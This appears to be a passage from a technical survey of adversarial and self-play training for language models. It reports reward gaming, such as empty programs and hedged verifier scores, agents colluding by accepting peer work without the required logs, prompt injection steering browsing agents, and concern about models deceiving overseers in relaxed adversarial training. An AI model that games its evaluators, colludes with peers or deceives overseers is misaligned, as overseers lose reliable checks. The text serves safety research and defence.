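A reliable outside check does not prevent every failure of this kind. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to score them in pairs. Real tests determined which programs were correct, so the model could not earn reward as a judge by approving everything. The paper still describes two ways training could go wrong.

In the "safe bet" collapse, the verifier gives every program a score near 0.5. Suppose its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A score of 0.5 then always earns 0.5. A verifier that can't tell whether a program works earns no more on average by guessing 0 or 1, and it risks earning nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward for scores more than 0.2 from the true value. Under this rule, a score of 0.5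 earns nothing, while a score of 1 earns an average of 0.6 if the program has a 60% chance of being correct.

The drawback is that the verifier has to give confident scores even when it is uncertain, so its scores are poor estimates of probability. RARO instead rewards its discriminator for declaring a tie when it is uncertain.

The "empty solution" failure comes from adding the rewards for writing and judging together. An empty program earns no reward as a solution, but it is very easy to recognise as wrong. The model can therefore earn a judging reward by writing two empty programs and scoring both zero. Training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program prevents this by removing the reward for pairs in which both programs are wrong.

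On three programming benchmarks, joint training with both remedies raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of samples. These figures are for the complete method, so they don't show how much each remedy contributed.

### Collusion between agents that check each other

Even a check that is usually right can reward careless judging. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that run on the same model and review each other's work over ten episodes. An agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete work log. In the main test, the message limits allow about 1,000 characters per episode, but the logs usually contain 3,000 to 17,000, so rejection is the only verdict that follows the rule.

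After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the actual quality of the work. A correct verdict earns 10 points. The partner's work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting without evidence earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting without evidence earns 1.3. Before any training by Luo and colleagues, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes, but never in the first. Their weights did not change during the interaction, but they kept notes on the feedback and gradually convinced themselves to drop the rule against doing so.

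A penalty for accepting bad work would have to be very large. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and p is the probability that the partner is right, the additional penalty must exceed

(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

to make rejection worthwhile. This is about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so better partners require larger penalties. Luo and colleagues instead tied the training reward to the evidence:

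| | Verdict matches the work's quality | Verdict doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete log received** | +1 | −1 |
| **No complete log, agent rejects** | 0 | 0 |
| **No complete log, agent accepts** | −1 | −1 |

A program checks whether the log has arrived, so the agents can't earn reward by agreeing with each other. Without a log, rejecting is always better than accepting, however reliable the partner is. A correct verdict with a log earns more than a rejection without one, so the agents still have a reason to obtain evidence. The method also rewards each agent for solving its own tasks, because training only the reviewing role reduced task success.

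After training on 192 six-episode interactions, collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, while task success stayed about the same, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%. The agents still accepted the work 92.3% of the time when the complete log arrived, about as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner, accepting work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

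The results come from one environment and ten held-out task sequences, and they depend on a rule that a program can check. When message limits allowed the agents to send whole logs, acceptances without a verified log fell less, from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts. Many of these acceptances followed a complete or nearly complete log that failed the check because of its format.

### A guarantee about confidence

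*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic theory of models that reward themselves without an outside check. In its analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's probability of writing it. Each round trains the model on n comparisons between its own answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous version.

They prove a bound on how often the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this share of prompts is at most

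1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

The quantity κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty, as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The proof assumes that:

- the available models include the one that is optimal for the training objective;
- the most likely answer to every prompt has a probability of at least c in every round;
- the logarithm of that probability exceeds the logarithm of the runner-up's by at least γ.

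The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially over the rounds, which Fu, Wang and colleagues interpret as recovery from a poor start. But the assumption about c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the term with κ₀ can't exceed 1/√c. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. The assumption also rules out a severe loss of confidence during training, which is part of what a stability guarantee should prove.

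More importantly, the theorem is about confidence, not correctness. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. With a KL weight of 1, each ideal update squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. After five rounds, the model gives the first wrong answer about 99% of the time and the right answer about 1%. This would count as success under the theorem. Self-rewarding can improve a model whose most likely answer is usually right, but it also reinforces the model's mistakes on prompts where that answer is wrong, as in the consensus trap.

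### Exploitable weaknesses in Go

In the board game Go, the rules determine the winner, so a program can't raise its reward by fooling a judge. KataGo, which learned mainly by playing against itself, became much stronger than any human. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against it. The adversaries had learned to lead KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well themselves. Human experts could copy the strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs without further training of the adversaries.

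An equilibrium strategy would win at least half of its games on average if the players took turns moving first. KataGo's losses show that self-play had left it far from equilibrium, even though it was very strong against ordinary opponents. This was probably because its training rarely produced the strange positions that the adversaries created. A language model's high win rate against its earlier versions is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

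Training against the known attack did not remove KataGo's underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one, which suggests that the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the attack but not to avoid it in general.

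## Iterated red-teaming of the model

Developers put language models through the same cycle of attack and retraining as the Go programs, mostly to stop the models from giving harmful answers. In each round, they search for prompts that elicit such answers, then retrain the model. The evaluator, usually a classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless, often stays fixed.

### The loop and its origin

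A typical round goes as follows:

1. An attacker, either a person or a language model, writes prompts. An attacking model earns reward when the target model's answer is harmful.
2. A judge labels each answer, and sometimes the prompt as well.
3. A KL penalty or a reward for variety discourages the attacker from repeating one successful prompt.
4. Developers train the target on the prompts that worked, mixed with harmless ones that it should answer.
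5. They measure how often the new target gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.
6. The attacker trains against the new target, and the next round begins.

Perez, Huang and colleagues built the attacking half of this loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed target, using a classifier's prediction as the reward and adding a KL penalty. Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.4 to 0.3 made the attacker's questions noticeably less varied.

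Suppose the starting attacker is equally likely to write two prompts, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best attacker sends the more successful prompt 73% of the time. With a weight of 0.01, it sends that prompt almost every time, so the target would learn to resist it and remain vulnerable to the other.

*MART* (2023) also trained the target repeatedly. In each round, an adversarial model wrote new prompts for the latest version of the target, and the developers then fine-tuned the target to respond safely. After several rounds, the target was no less helpful, and its rate of unsafe answers had fallen by 84.7% as measured by a reward model but by only 53.7% as judged by people. The target may have learned partly to satisfy the reward model, which could help explain the gap.

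### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces separate rounds with continuous training. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender and is trained in both roles at every step.

The training data contains 26,000 short requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar in form. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, trying to disguise the harmful requests and to make the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender answers both the rewritten and the unchanged requests. Both roles write out their reasoning before acting, and neither receives the other's. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, then classifies whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

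The defender gains a point for a harmless answer and loses one for a harmful answer. It gains another for refusing a harmful prompt or complying with a harmless one, and loses one for doing the opposite. If both parts have equal weight, its total is:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Harmless prompt** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The harmless prompts keep the defender from maximizing its reward by refusing everything. That strategy would earn the maximum of 2 if every prompt were harmful, but it earns an average of 1 when half are harmless.

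The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus if rewriting the prompt doesn't change whether it is harmful. Both roles also earn a small reward for following the required format. Nothing directly rewards varied attacks, so variety has to come from the range of starting requests and the defender's continual changes.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. The proof relies on these assumptions, some of them implicit:

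- The players' interests are exactly opposed, so whatever one gains the other loses.
- The reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. "Safe" therefore means safe according to the judge.
- The defender is able to refuse every prompt, and a refusal never earns less than 0.
- The attacker is able to send any prompt, and to send the same one every time.
- The defender has one fixed answer to each prompt.
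- Both players have reached the equilibrium. The theorem does not show that training gets them there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would give the defender a reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward is −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

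The assumption of a fixed answer matters because language models normally sample their answers. Suppose the defender's average reward at equilibrium is 0, and there is a prompt that the attacker never sends. The defender answers it well 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, for a reward of -1. Its average reward on that prompt is 0.2, so the attacker would do worse by switching to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its answers, because the prompt never comes up. The players can therefore stay at equilibrium while 40% of the defender's answers to this prompt are unsafe.

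The theorem also fits the actual training less closely than Liu and colleagues suggest. They treat the additional rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of their example limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out refusing everything, the strategy the proof depends on. A repaired proof would need a defender that always refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely, which is what the training is meant to produce. The theorem also requires a negative reward for a harmful answer to a harmless prompt, but in the table above such an answer earns 0. Giving harmfulness more weight than refusal would fix this.

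The theorem therefore supports training both roles, though it does not guarantee that the trained model is safe. A defender trained against a fixed attacker gets no reward for handling prompts that this attacker never sends.

### Diversity, safety and side effects

Liu and colleagues found that training both the attacker and the defender, as Self-RedTeam does, produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with the fixed opponent used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. Self-RedTeam's attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. The attacker with the fixed opponent also became worse at preserving the nature of the original requests, so some of its apparent successes came from changing the task.

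The next table shows the effect on the defender, using a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. "Defender only" means training on a fixed set of prompts. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations written by the original model, to preserve its general abilities. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of disguised harmful requests, and the third column covers harmless requests that look harmful. AlpacaEval is a win rate against another model's answers in general conversation. All figures are percentages.

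| Version | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 | 80.4 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 | 68.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 | 69.1 |
| Defender only, with conversations | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 | 74.6 |
| Self-play, with conversations | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 | 74.3 |
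| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 | 79.9 |

Self-play made the model safer than training on fixed prompts did, but it also led to slightly more over-refusal. Part of the safety advantage may come from extra data, since the attacker's prompts gave self-play 50% more training examples. The advantage was less consistent on other models. On HarmBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 14.4% of the disguised requests after self-play with conversations and 13.7% after defender-only training with conversations.

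Adding ordinary conversations restored the model's AlpacaEval score but reversed some of the safety gain. It did not fully restore the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Scores on IFEval, which measures this ability, fell by 6 to 9 points on all four models for which Liu and colleagues report them. They describe the loss of capability as minimal, which is true of most of their knowledge and reasoning tests.

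For this Qwen model, the version without hidden reasoning looks like the better compromise. But on the Llama model, that version answered only 52.8% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method. A developer who tested only for harmful answers would have missed this. They would also have missed a similar problem with latent adversarial training, a competing method, which cut the Llama model's harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 13.8% but reduced compliance with another set of harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%.

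Liu and colleagues ran a harder test with three automated attack methods that were not used in training. These methods adapt their prompts to the model under attack. X-Teaming works over several turns of conversation, and the other two use single prompts. The table gives their success rates (%) before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Attacker | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
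|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 88 → 62 | 88 → 80 | 76 → 66 |
| PAIR | 29.7 → 14.8 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 21.8 → 10.8 |
| AutoDAN | 51.8 → 45.2 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

The training carried over to new attackers, but the models are still far from the theorem's safe equilibrium. After training, X-Teaming still succeeded on 80% of the 50 harmful behaviours tested, perhaps because Self-RedTeam practises only on single prompts. The rate before training was 88%, a difference of four successes that could be chance.

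Because other models judged the attacks, these results also help answer the concern that the defender had only learned to score well with WildGuard. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. This model did better on 8 of 11 measures than the version trained with WildGuard. The improvement is therefore not specific to one judge, though errors common to all the judges could still inflate it.

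### Red-teaming agents at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

AI companies use similar loops to protect agents that read emails and web pages. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The attacker here controls only part of the agent's input, and the harm comes from the agent's actions, such as sending private data to a stranger.

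*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, evaluates defences first against fixed attacks and then against adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini on adversarial examples, evaluated Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks, and examined how to combine the training with other defences. Testing with adaptive attacks is essential after such training because the model may have learned only to recognise the known attacks, as the Go programs apparently did.

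*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's red-teaming loop for the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to find prompt injections that work against the agent. According to statements quoted by ITPro, the company continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. TechInformed reported that in December 2025, after the search uncovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI released an adversarially trained version of the agent with tighter safeguards.

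Prioritizing successful attacks saves a lot of computation. If only 2% of the known attacks still work, a random batch of 100 contains only about two that reveal a weakness. But the agent may lose its resistance to attacks that are no longer in its training, much as DR Tulu's agent could return to a bad behavior once the criterion against it was gone. Developers can guard against this by also testing each new version on the old attacks.

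Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The loop is therefore meant to find new attacks before criminals do. Its success depends on how quickly OpenAI finds and fixes weaknesses, and on whether OpenAI's attacker finds the same ones that outsiders would.

### Failures that are very rare

For some applications, a lower failure rate isn't enough because a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, made an early attempt to train a model to avoid any failure. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was an injury to a fictional character. A language model received three sentences of a story and was supposed to add one more without introducing any injury.

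They left the story-writing model alone and trained a classifier to filter its sentences, so the attackers' task was to find injuries that the classifier would miss. People checked the labels. The attacks came in three stages, and each added examples to the classifier's training data:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand.
- GPT-3 paraphrased handwritten examples, which added 12,514.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 more with software that helped them revise their text.

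The finished filter blocked any sentence that the classifier scored as more than about 0.18% likely to contain an injury. It also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the language model could write replacements, and raters found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones.

Adversarial training made failures harder to find. Contractors' average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary stories, the training made no measurable difference, and the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after it. With so few misses, even a test of 100,000 examples would have been too small to detect a modest improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the reliability to the strict threshold, which could be applied to the original classifier just as well.

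Doubling the search time is also a small gain for a system that must never fail. At 26 minutes per failure, a contractor with the software would still find about 18 in an eight-hour day, down from about 37.

The researchers later said that their first public account of the project had been too positive. They had hoped for a classifier with no failures they could find, and had fallen well short. One of them took about 40 minutes to write a passage with an unmistakable, fatal injury that the classifier rated only 0.10% likely to be injurious. They also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of their attacks. That would explain why the contractors needed more time even though the failure rate on ordinary stories stayed the same.

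Their explanations are useful for designing later loops. The contractors were asked to get the lowest possible score from the classifier for a passage that still contained an injury, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had little chance to learn from severe ones. Rewarding severity might have produced better training data. The researchers also updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse tactics that worked. More frequent updates would have forced them to look for new ones, as Self-RedTeam's defender forces its attacker to do. Finally, the classifier was small and often failed because it didn't understand the text, so the experiment doesn't show how well adversarial training would work on a model that understands what it must avoid.

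### Describing an input instead of producing it

Even with a perfect search, red-teaming can't train a model on inputs that nobody can produce yet. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. A model could behave well on every input except those that contain the factors. No attacker could write such a prompt during training, but anybody could write one after the factors became public.

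Paul Christiano, an AI-alignment researcher, proposed relaxing the attacker's task to deal with such cases. The attacker only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges how the model would behave on them. Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The aim is to prevent only unacceptable behaviour, which might include deceiving the developers but doesn't include honest mistakes.

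Christiano's version has to restrict what the attacker may describe. If "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" were allowed, the description would assume the failure it was supposed to reveal, and no model could avoid the penalty. Hubinger instead weights each description by how likely it is to apply. The attacker looks for the description that maximises

P(an input in deployment fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits)

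and the model's penalty is the overseer's estimate of this product. Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the overseer expects the model to behave unacceptably on 90% of those. The product is 0.9 in a million. If programming requests make up 20% of inputs and the model misbehaves on one in a million of them, the product is only 0.2 in a million, so the attacker should choose the description with the factors. A description that assumes bad behaviour no longer needs a special ban, because its first probability is tiny if such inputs are rare.

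The overseer can't test the model on these inputs, so it has to predict its behaviour by examining how the model works internally. Hubinger lists what must hold for this to succeed:

- When the overseer considers unacceptable behaviour unlikely, it really is unlikely.
- If the model is dangerous, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
- The attacker can find that description without too much difficulty.
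- Training can find a model that satisfies the overseer.

The overseer is a strengthened version of the model itself, helped by people and by tools for inspecting the model's internal workings, so if the model has gone wrong, the overseer may have too. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust. When the overseer detects a problem, it searches the saved versions of the model for the point where the problem began, and training restarts from just before that point. This works only if the model can't learn to deceive the overseer between checks.

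A reader of Hubinger's proposal objected that the penalty might make a model's bad behaviour harder to detect. Training on the overseer's verdict rewards the model for appearing acceptable, even if it isn't.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer's verdict only has to be reliable before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, nothing is deliberately trying to fool the overseer, and the danger is the more ordinary one that training fits the errors in the verdict. He thought this problem was solvable, and hoped to use the verdict to enforce a simple, easily checked property that rules out deception, such as the model having no goals beyond its immediate task.

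The reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues' policies overoptimised their reward models without trying to deceive anyone. Checking a simple property should leave fewer errors to exploit than judging behaviour in general. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether such a property exists and whether an overseer can verify it from the model's internals.

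## Keeping two learners in balance

Every method that trains a generator and an evaluator together depends on the two learning at compatible speeds. Each learner adjusts to the other's current behaviour, which has changed by the next step. Both can improve steadily this way, but even in very simple games they can also keep adjusting to each other without ever settling.

### Why the players can miss the equilibrium

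One player chooses a number x and tries to lower the product xy. The other chooses y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the product alone. Suppose both take a gradient step of size η at the same time:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times larger. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With η = 0.05, the players need 200 steps to travel about as far around, and the distance still grows by 28%. If they move in turn, so that y responds to the new x, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

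Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a tiny GAN. All the reference outputs are the number 0, the generator always produces a number θ, and the discriminator's score for an output is that output times ψ. Near the equilibrium, θ and ψ behave like x and y, spiralling outwards under simultaneous updates and circling under alternating ones. Extra discriminator steps do not fully solve the problem either. The paper shows that Wasserstein GANs, a variant with a different loss, may not converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step.

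Penalizing the discriminator for changing its score sharply around the reference outputs does help. The equivalent in the xy game penalizes the second player by y²/2, which changes its update to y + η(x − y). Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium now falls below 0.01 in 100 steps. Mescheder and colleagues proved that GANs with such a penalty converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium and take small enough steps. The proof doesn't apply to language models, which choose discrete tokens and learn from noisy samples of their own answers, so their developers rely mostly on practical remedies.

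### Average play and latest play

When players circle an equilibrium, the average of their values can still be close to it. In the 100-step run without the penalty, starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the final pair of values is 1.64 from the equilibrium, but the average of the pairs is 0.26 away. The average is closer because points on opposite sides of the loop cancel.

The general argument, like the one for preference games, uses regret, a player's shortfall against the best fixed choice. Limit x and y to values between −1 and 1, and suppose that neither player's total regret after T rounds exceeds R. The best fixed y would have earned T × |average x|, and the best fixed x would have saved its player T × |average y|. The players' actual results cancel when the two regrets are added, which leaves

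|average x| + |average y| ≤ 2R / T

If R grows more slowly than T, both averages approach zero, even if the latest x and y keep circling. The limits matter because without them, constant steps widen the loops so much that the averages eventually drift away from zero too.

This result is hard to use with neural networks. Averaging the weights of saved models doesn't average their behaviour, and a developer who picked a saved model at random for each prompt would have to keep them all, including the poor early ones. A more practical approximation is to train the evaluator on a mixture of old and new outputs, so that it responds to the generator's average behaviour. Game theorists call the full version of this idea fictitious play. This makes the evaluator steadier, but the developer still deploys the latest generator, which the theorem doesn't cover.

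### Four ways to lose the balance

| Failure | What goes wrong | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator too strong | It rejects almost everything, so better and worse attempts earn nearly the same reward | Discriminator accuracy near 100%, and almost equal rewards within a group |
| Evaluator too weak | The generator earns reward from faults that the evaluator can't detect | The reward rises, but independent measures of quality don't |
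| Forgetting | The evaluator learns to penalise a new exploit and stops penalising an old one | Old habits return, and saved exploits score well again |
| Loss of variety | The generator repeats a few outputs that score well | Outputs increasingly resemble one another |

A discriminator's accuracy can fall to 50% either because the generator now matches the references or because the discriminator has stopped learning. In R-AIRL, their method for learning from expert solutions, Fanconi and colleagues therefore treat falling accuracy as a sign of progress only if the policy also solves more held-out problems.

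### Controlling the evaluator's speed

Most of these systems begin with a warm-up. The discriminator trains alone for 250 steps in R-AIRL and for 20 in VARL, which Damani and colleagues combine with a correctness check. In the music study, Wu and colleagues instead train both models from the start, with one discriminator update for every five policy updates during the first 200. ARA uses the same schedule for its Auditor, which looks for exploits, and its Hacker, which produces them.

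After the warm-up, three of the systems use a gate that updates the evaluator only when the generator is doing well against it:

- In the music study, the average realism reward over the last three policy updates must exceed 1. A sequence earns exactly 1 if the discriminator considers it 63% likely to come from a real song.
- In ARA, the Auditor's average estimate that the Hacker's recent answers are genuine must exceed 0.5.
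- In VARL, the discriminator's accuracy on the latest batch must fall below 80%.

The gate greatly affected how often the music discriminator learned. It was updated 40 times in the first 200 policy updates but only 27 times in the next 800, or about once every 30 policy updates.

A gate that relies on an average can also miss a rare exploit. Suppose ARA's Auditor estimates 0.95 for one type of exploit and 0.2 for everything else. If 10% of the Hacker's answers use the exploit, the average is 0.275, and the Auditor stays frozen. The exploit has to spread to more than 40% of the answers before the Auditor starts to learn about it. This delay does little harm in ARA, where the Hacker only supplies examples. In the music study and VARL, however, the generator is the model that people will use, and it keeps learning the exploit until the gate opens.

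R-AIRL does the opposite, giving its discriminator three updates for every policy update. Fanconi and colleagues reason that a single update would leave the discriminator undertrained and its reward noisy and easy to hack. Judging a line of reasoning is probably harder than recognising a dull chord sequence, so both choices may be sensible. How fast each model learns also depends on its learning rate. The music discriminator's peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's, while the R-AIRL discriminator's starting rate was only twice the policy's.

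### Remembering old exploits

A replay buffer stores earlier outputs and mixes them into the evaluator's training data. VARL fills half of each batch with the most recent correct outputs and half with a random sample of all correct outputs so far. The recent half helps the discriminator adapt to the generator's current outputs, and the random half keeps training it on older ones. R-AIRL's buffer holds only the 50 most recent batches, so it protects against short cycles but not long ones.

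ARA's buffer holds up to 1,000 exploits that the Auditor failed to recognise. When it is full, the system removes those the Auditor now detects easily. Beigi and colleagues call this a form of fictitious play, but true fictitious play would keep every past exploit in proportion to how often the Hacker used it. Concentrating on hard cases uses the space well, but once an exploit is removed, the buffer no longer protects the Auditor from forgetting it. VARL's random sample uses space less efficiently but reduces this risk.

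### Making the reward change less abruptly

R-AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), has no upper or lower limit, so Fanconi and colleagues clip it to a fixed range. With limits of −5 and 5, a token with D = 0.9999 gets a reward of 5 instead of 9.2.

ARA's Hacker trains against a target network, a slowly changing copy of the Auditor. Each update moves the copy's weights 0.5% of the way towards the current Auditor's, so the copy needs about 138 updates to absorb half of a sudden change. This prevents the Hacker from chasing every fluctuation. In the xy game, however, a target network makes the cycling worse, because x then responds to where y used to be. If x responds to a copy of y that moves a tenth of the way towards the real y at each step, the spiral eventually widens by 2.6% per step instead of 0.5%.

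Another approach is to update the data only between rounds. DIAL (Direct Iterative Adversarial Learning) keeps its preference data fixed within each round, so the generator has a stationary target. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) also works in rounds. Its generator writes reasoning that might have led to a given answer, and a critic tries to distinguish it from reasoning that a real model wrote. In each of five rounds, the generator writes 5,000 pieces of reasoning. Those that fool the critic become training data for the critic, and the rest become preference pairs for the generator. But the evaluator can't respond to a new exploit until the next round, so long rounds bring back the problem of a fixed reward.

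### What the ablations show

Beigi and colleagues varied ARA's settings one at a time. The table gives the Auditor's AUC and the final 8-billion-parameter policy's rates of sycophancy and code gaming.

| Setting | Sycophancy rate | Code gaming | Auditor's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.4% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| No warm-up | 40.5% | 25.5% | 0.77 |
| One Auditor update per 3 Hacker updates, instead of 5 | 40.6% | 24.1% | 0.78 |
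| One Auditor update per 10 Hacker updates | 38.2% | 22.2% | 0.79 |
| Gate opens at 0.4, instead of 0.5 | 39.2% | 22.8% | 0.78 |
| Gate opens at 0.7 | 38.1% | 21.0% | 0.80 |
| Buffer of 250 exploits, instead of 1,000 | 40.7% | 25.0% | 0.77 |
| Buffer of 2,000 exploits | 36.3% | 18.1% | 0.82 |
| Target network keeps 99% of its weights, instead of 99.5% | 38.1% | 21.5% | 0.80 |
| Target network keeps 99.9% | 36.7% | 18.9% | 0.82 |

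Training the Auditor more often hurt performance more than training it less often, in both the update-ratio and gate comparisons. This supports the concern about evaluators that become too strong too soon. The warm-up and a large enough buffer also helped, but the warm-up is the only mechanism that Beigi and colleagues removed completely. The other rows compare versions of a mechanism, so they don't show what would happen without it. Careful balancing improved ARA, but ARA kept most of its benefit with rough settings, and even the worst one was far better than plain PPO.

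There is less evidence for the other systems. Fanconi and colleagues tested six clipping ranges on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied between 52% and 58%, and the version without clipping was among the best, so they call clipping a secondary choice. They also varied the number of sampled answers and the way they labelled solutions, but not the buffer or the number of discriminator updates. Wu and colleagues tested the realism reward in several ways but did not test its schedule. Damani and colleagues' main analysis does not test the buffer, the warm-up or the gate. They acknowledge that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

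### The evaluator's size and inputs

Changing the training schedule cannot fix an evaluator that learns the wrong distinction. Wang first assumed that a small critic could judge a larger generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts. It still did well on held-out pairs of real and generated reasoning, but its scores gave the generator no useful training signal. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator, and stopped its initial training once it gave the real reasoning a probability of being genuine at least 0.2 higher than it gave the generated version. The account gives no figures or controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about size. But it illustrates why accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor test of an evaluator, since a shortcut can work equally well on new pairs from the same two sources.

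ARA's Auditor has only 25 to 50 million parameters and its Hacker has 7 or 8 billion, but the Auditor reads the activations of a large reward model, which has already done most of the processing needed to understand the text. The size gap therefore contradicts Wang's rule less than it seems to. The Auditor still had to be large enough, since versions with 5 to 10 million parameters had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.76. Detecting length bias required 25 million parameters, sycophancy 35 million and code gaming 50 million. Going up to 85 million added less than 2%.

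Giving an evaluator more information can also backfire. When Wu and colleagues showed their discriminator the melody as well as the chords, the diversity score of the accompaniment fell from 26.6 to 23.5, and its harmony got slightly worse. They suspect the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords, which made its task easier and its reward less useful.

### Measuring progress when the reward changes

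A reward curve shows only how each version of the generator scored against the evaluator in use at that point in training. In a hypothetical example, a developer saves three versions of both models during training, then tests every saved generator against every saved evaluator and records the average reward for each pair.

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator 1** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
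| **Generator 2** | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| **Generator 3** | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

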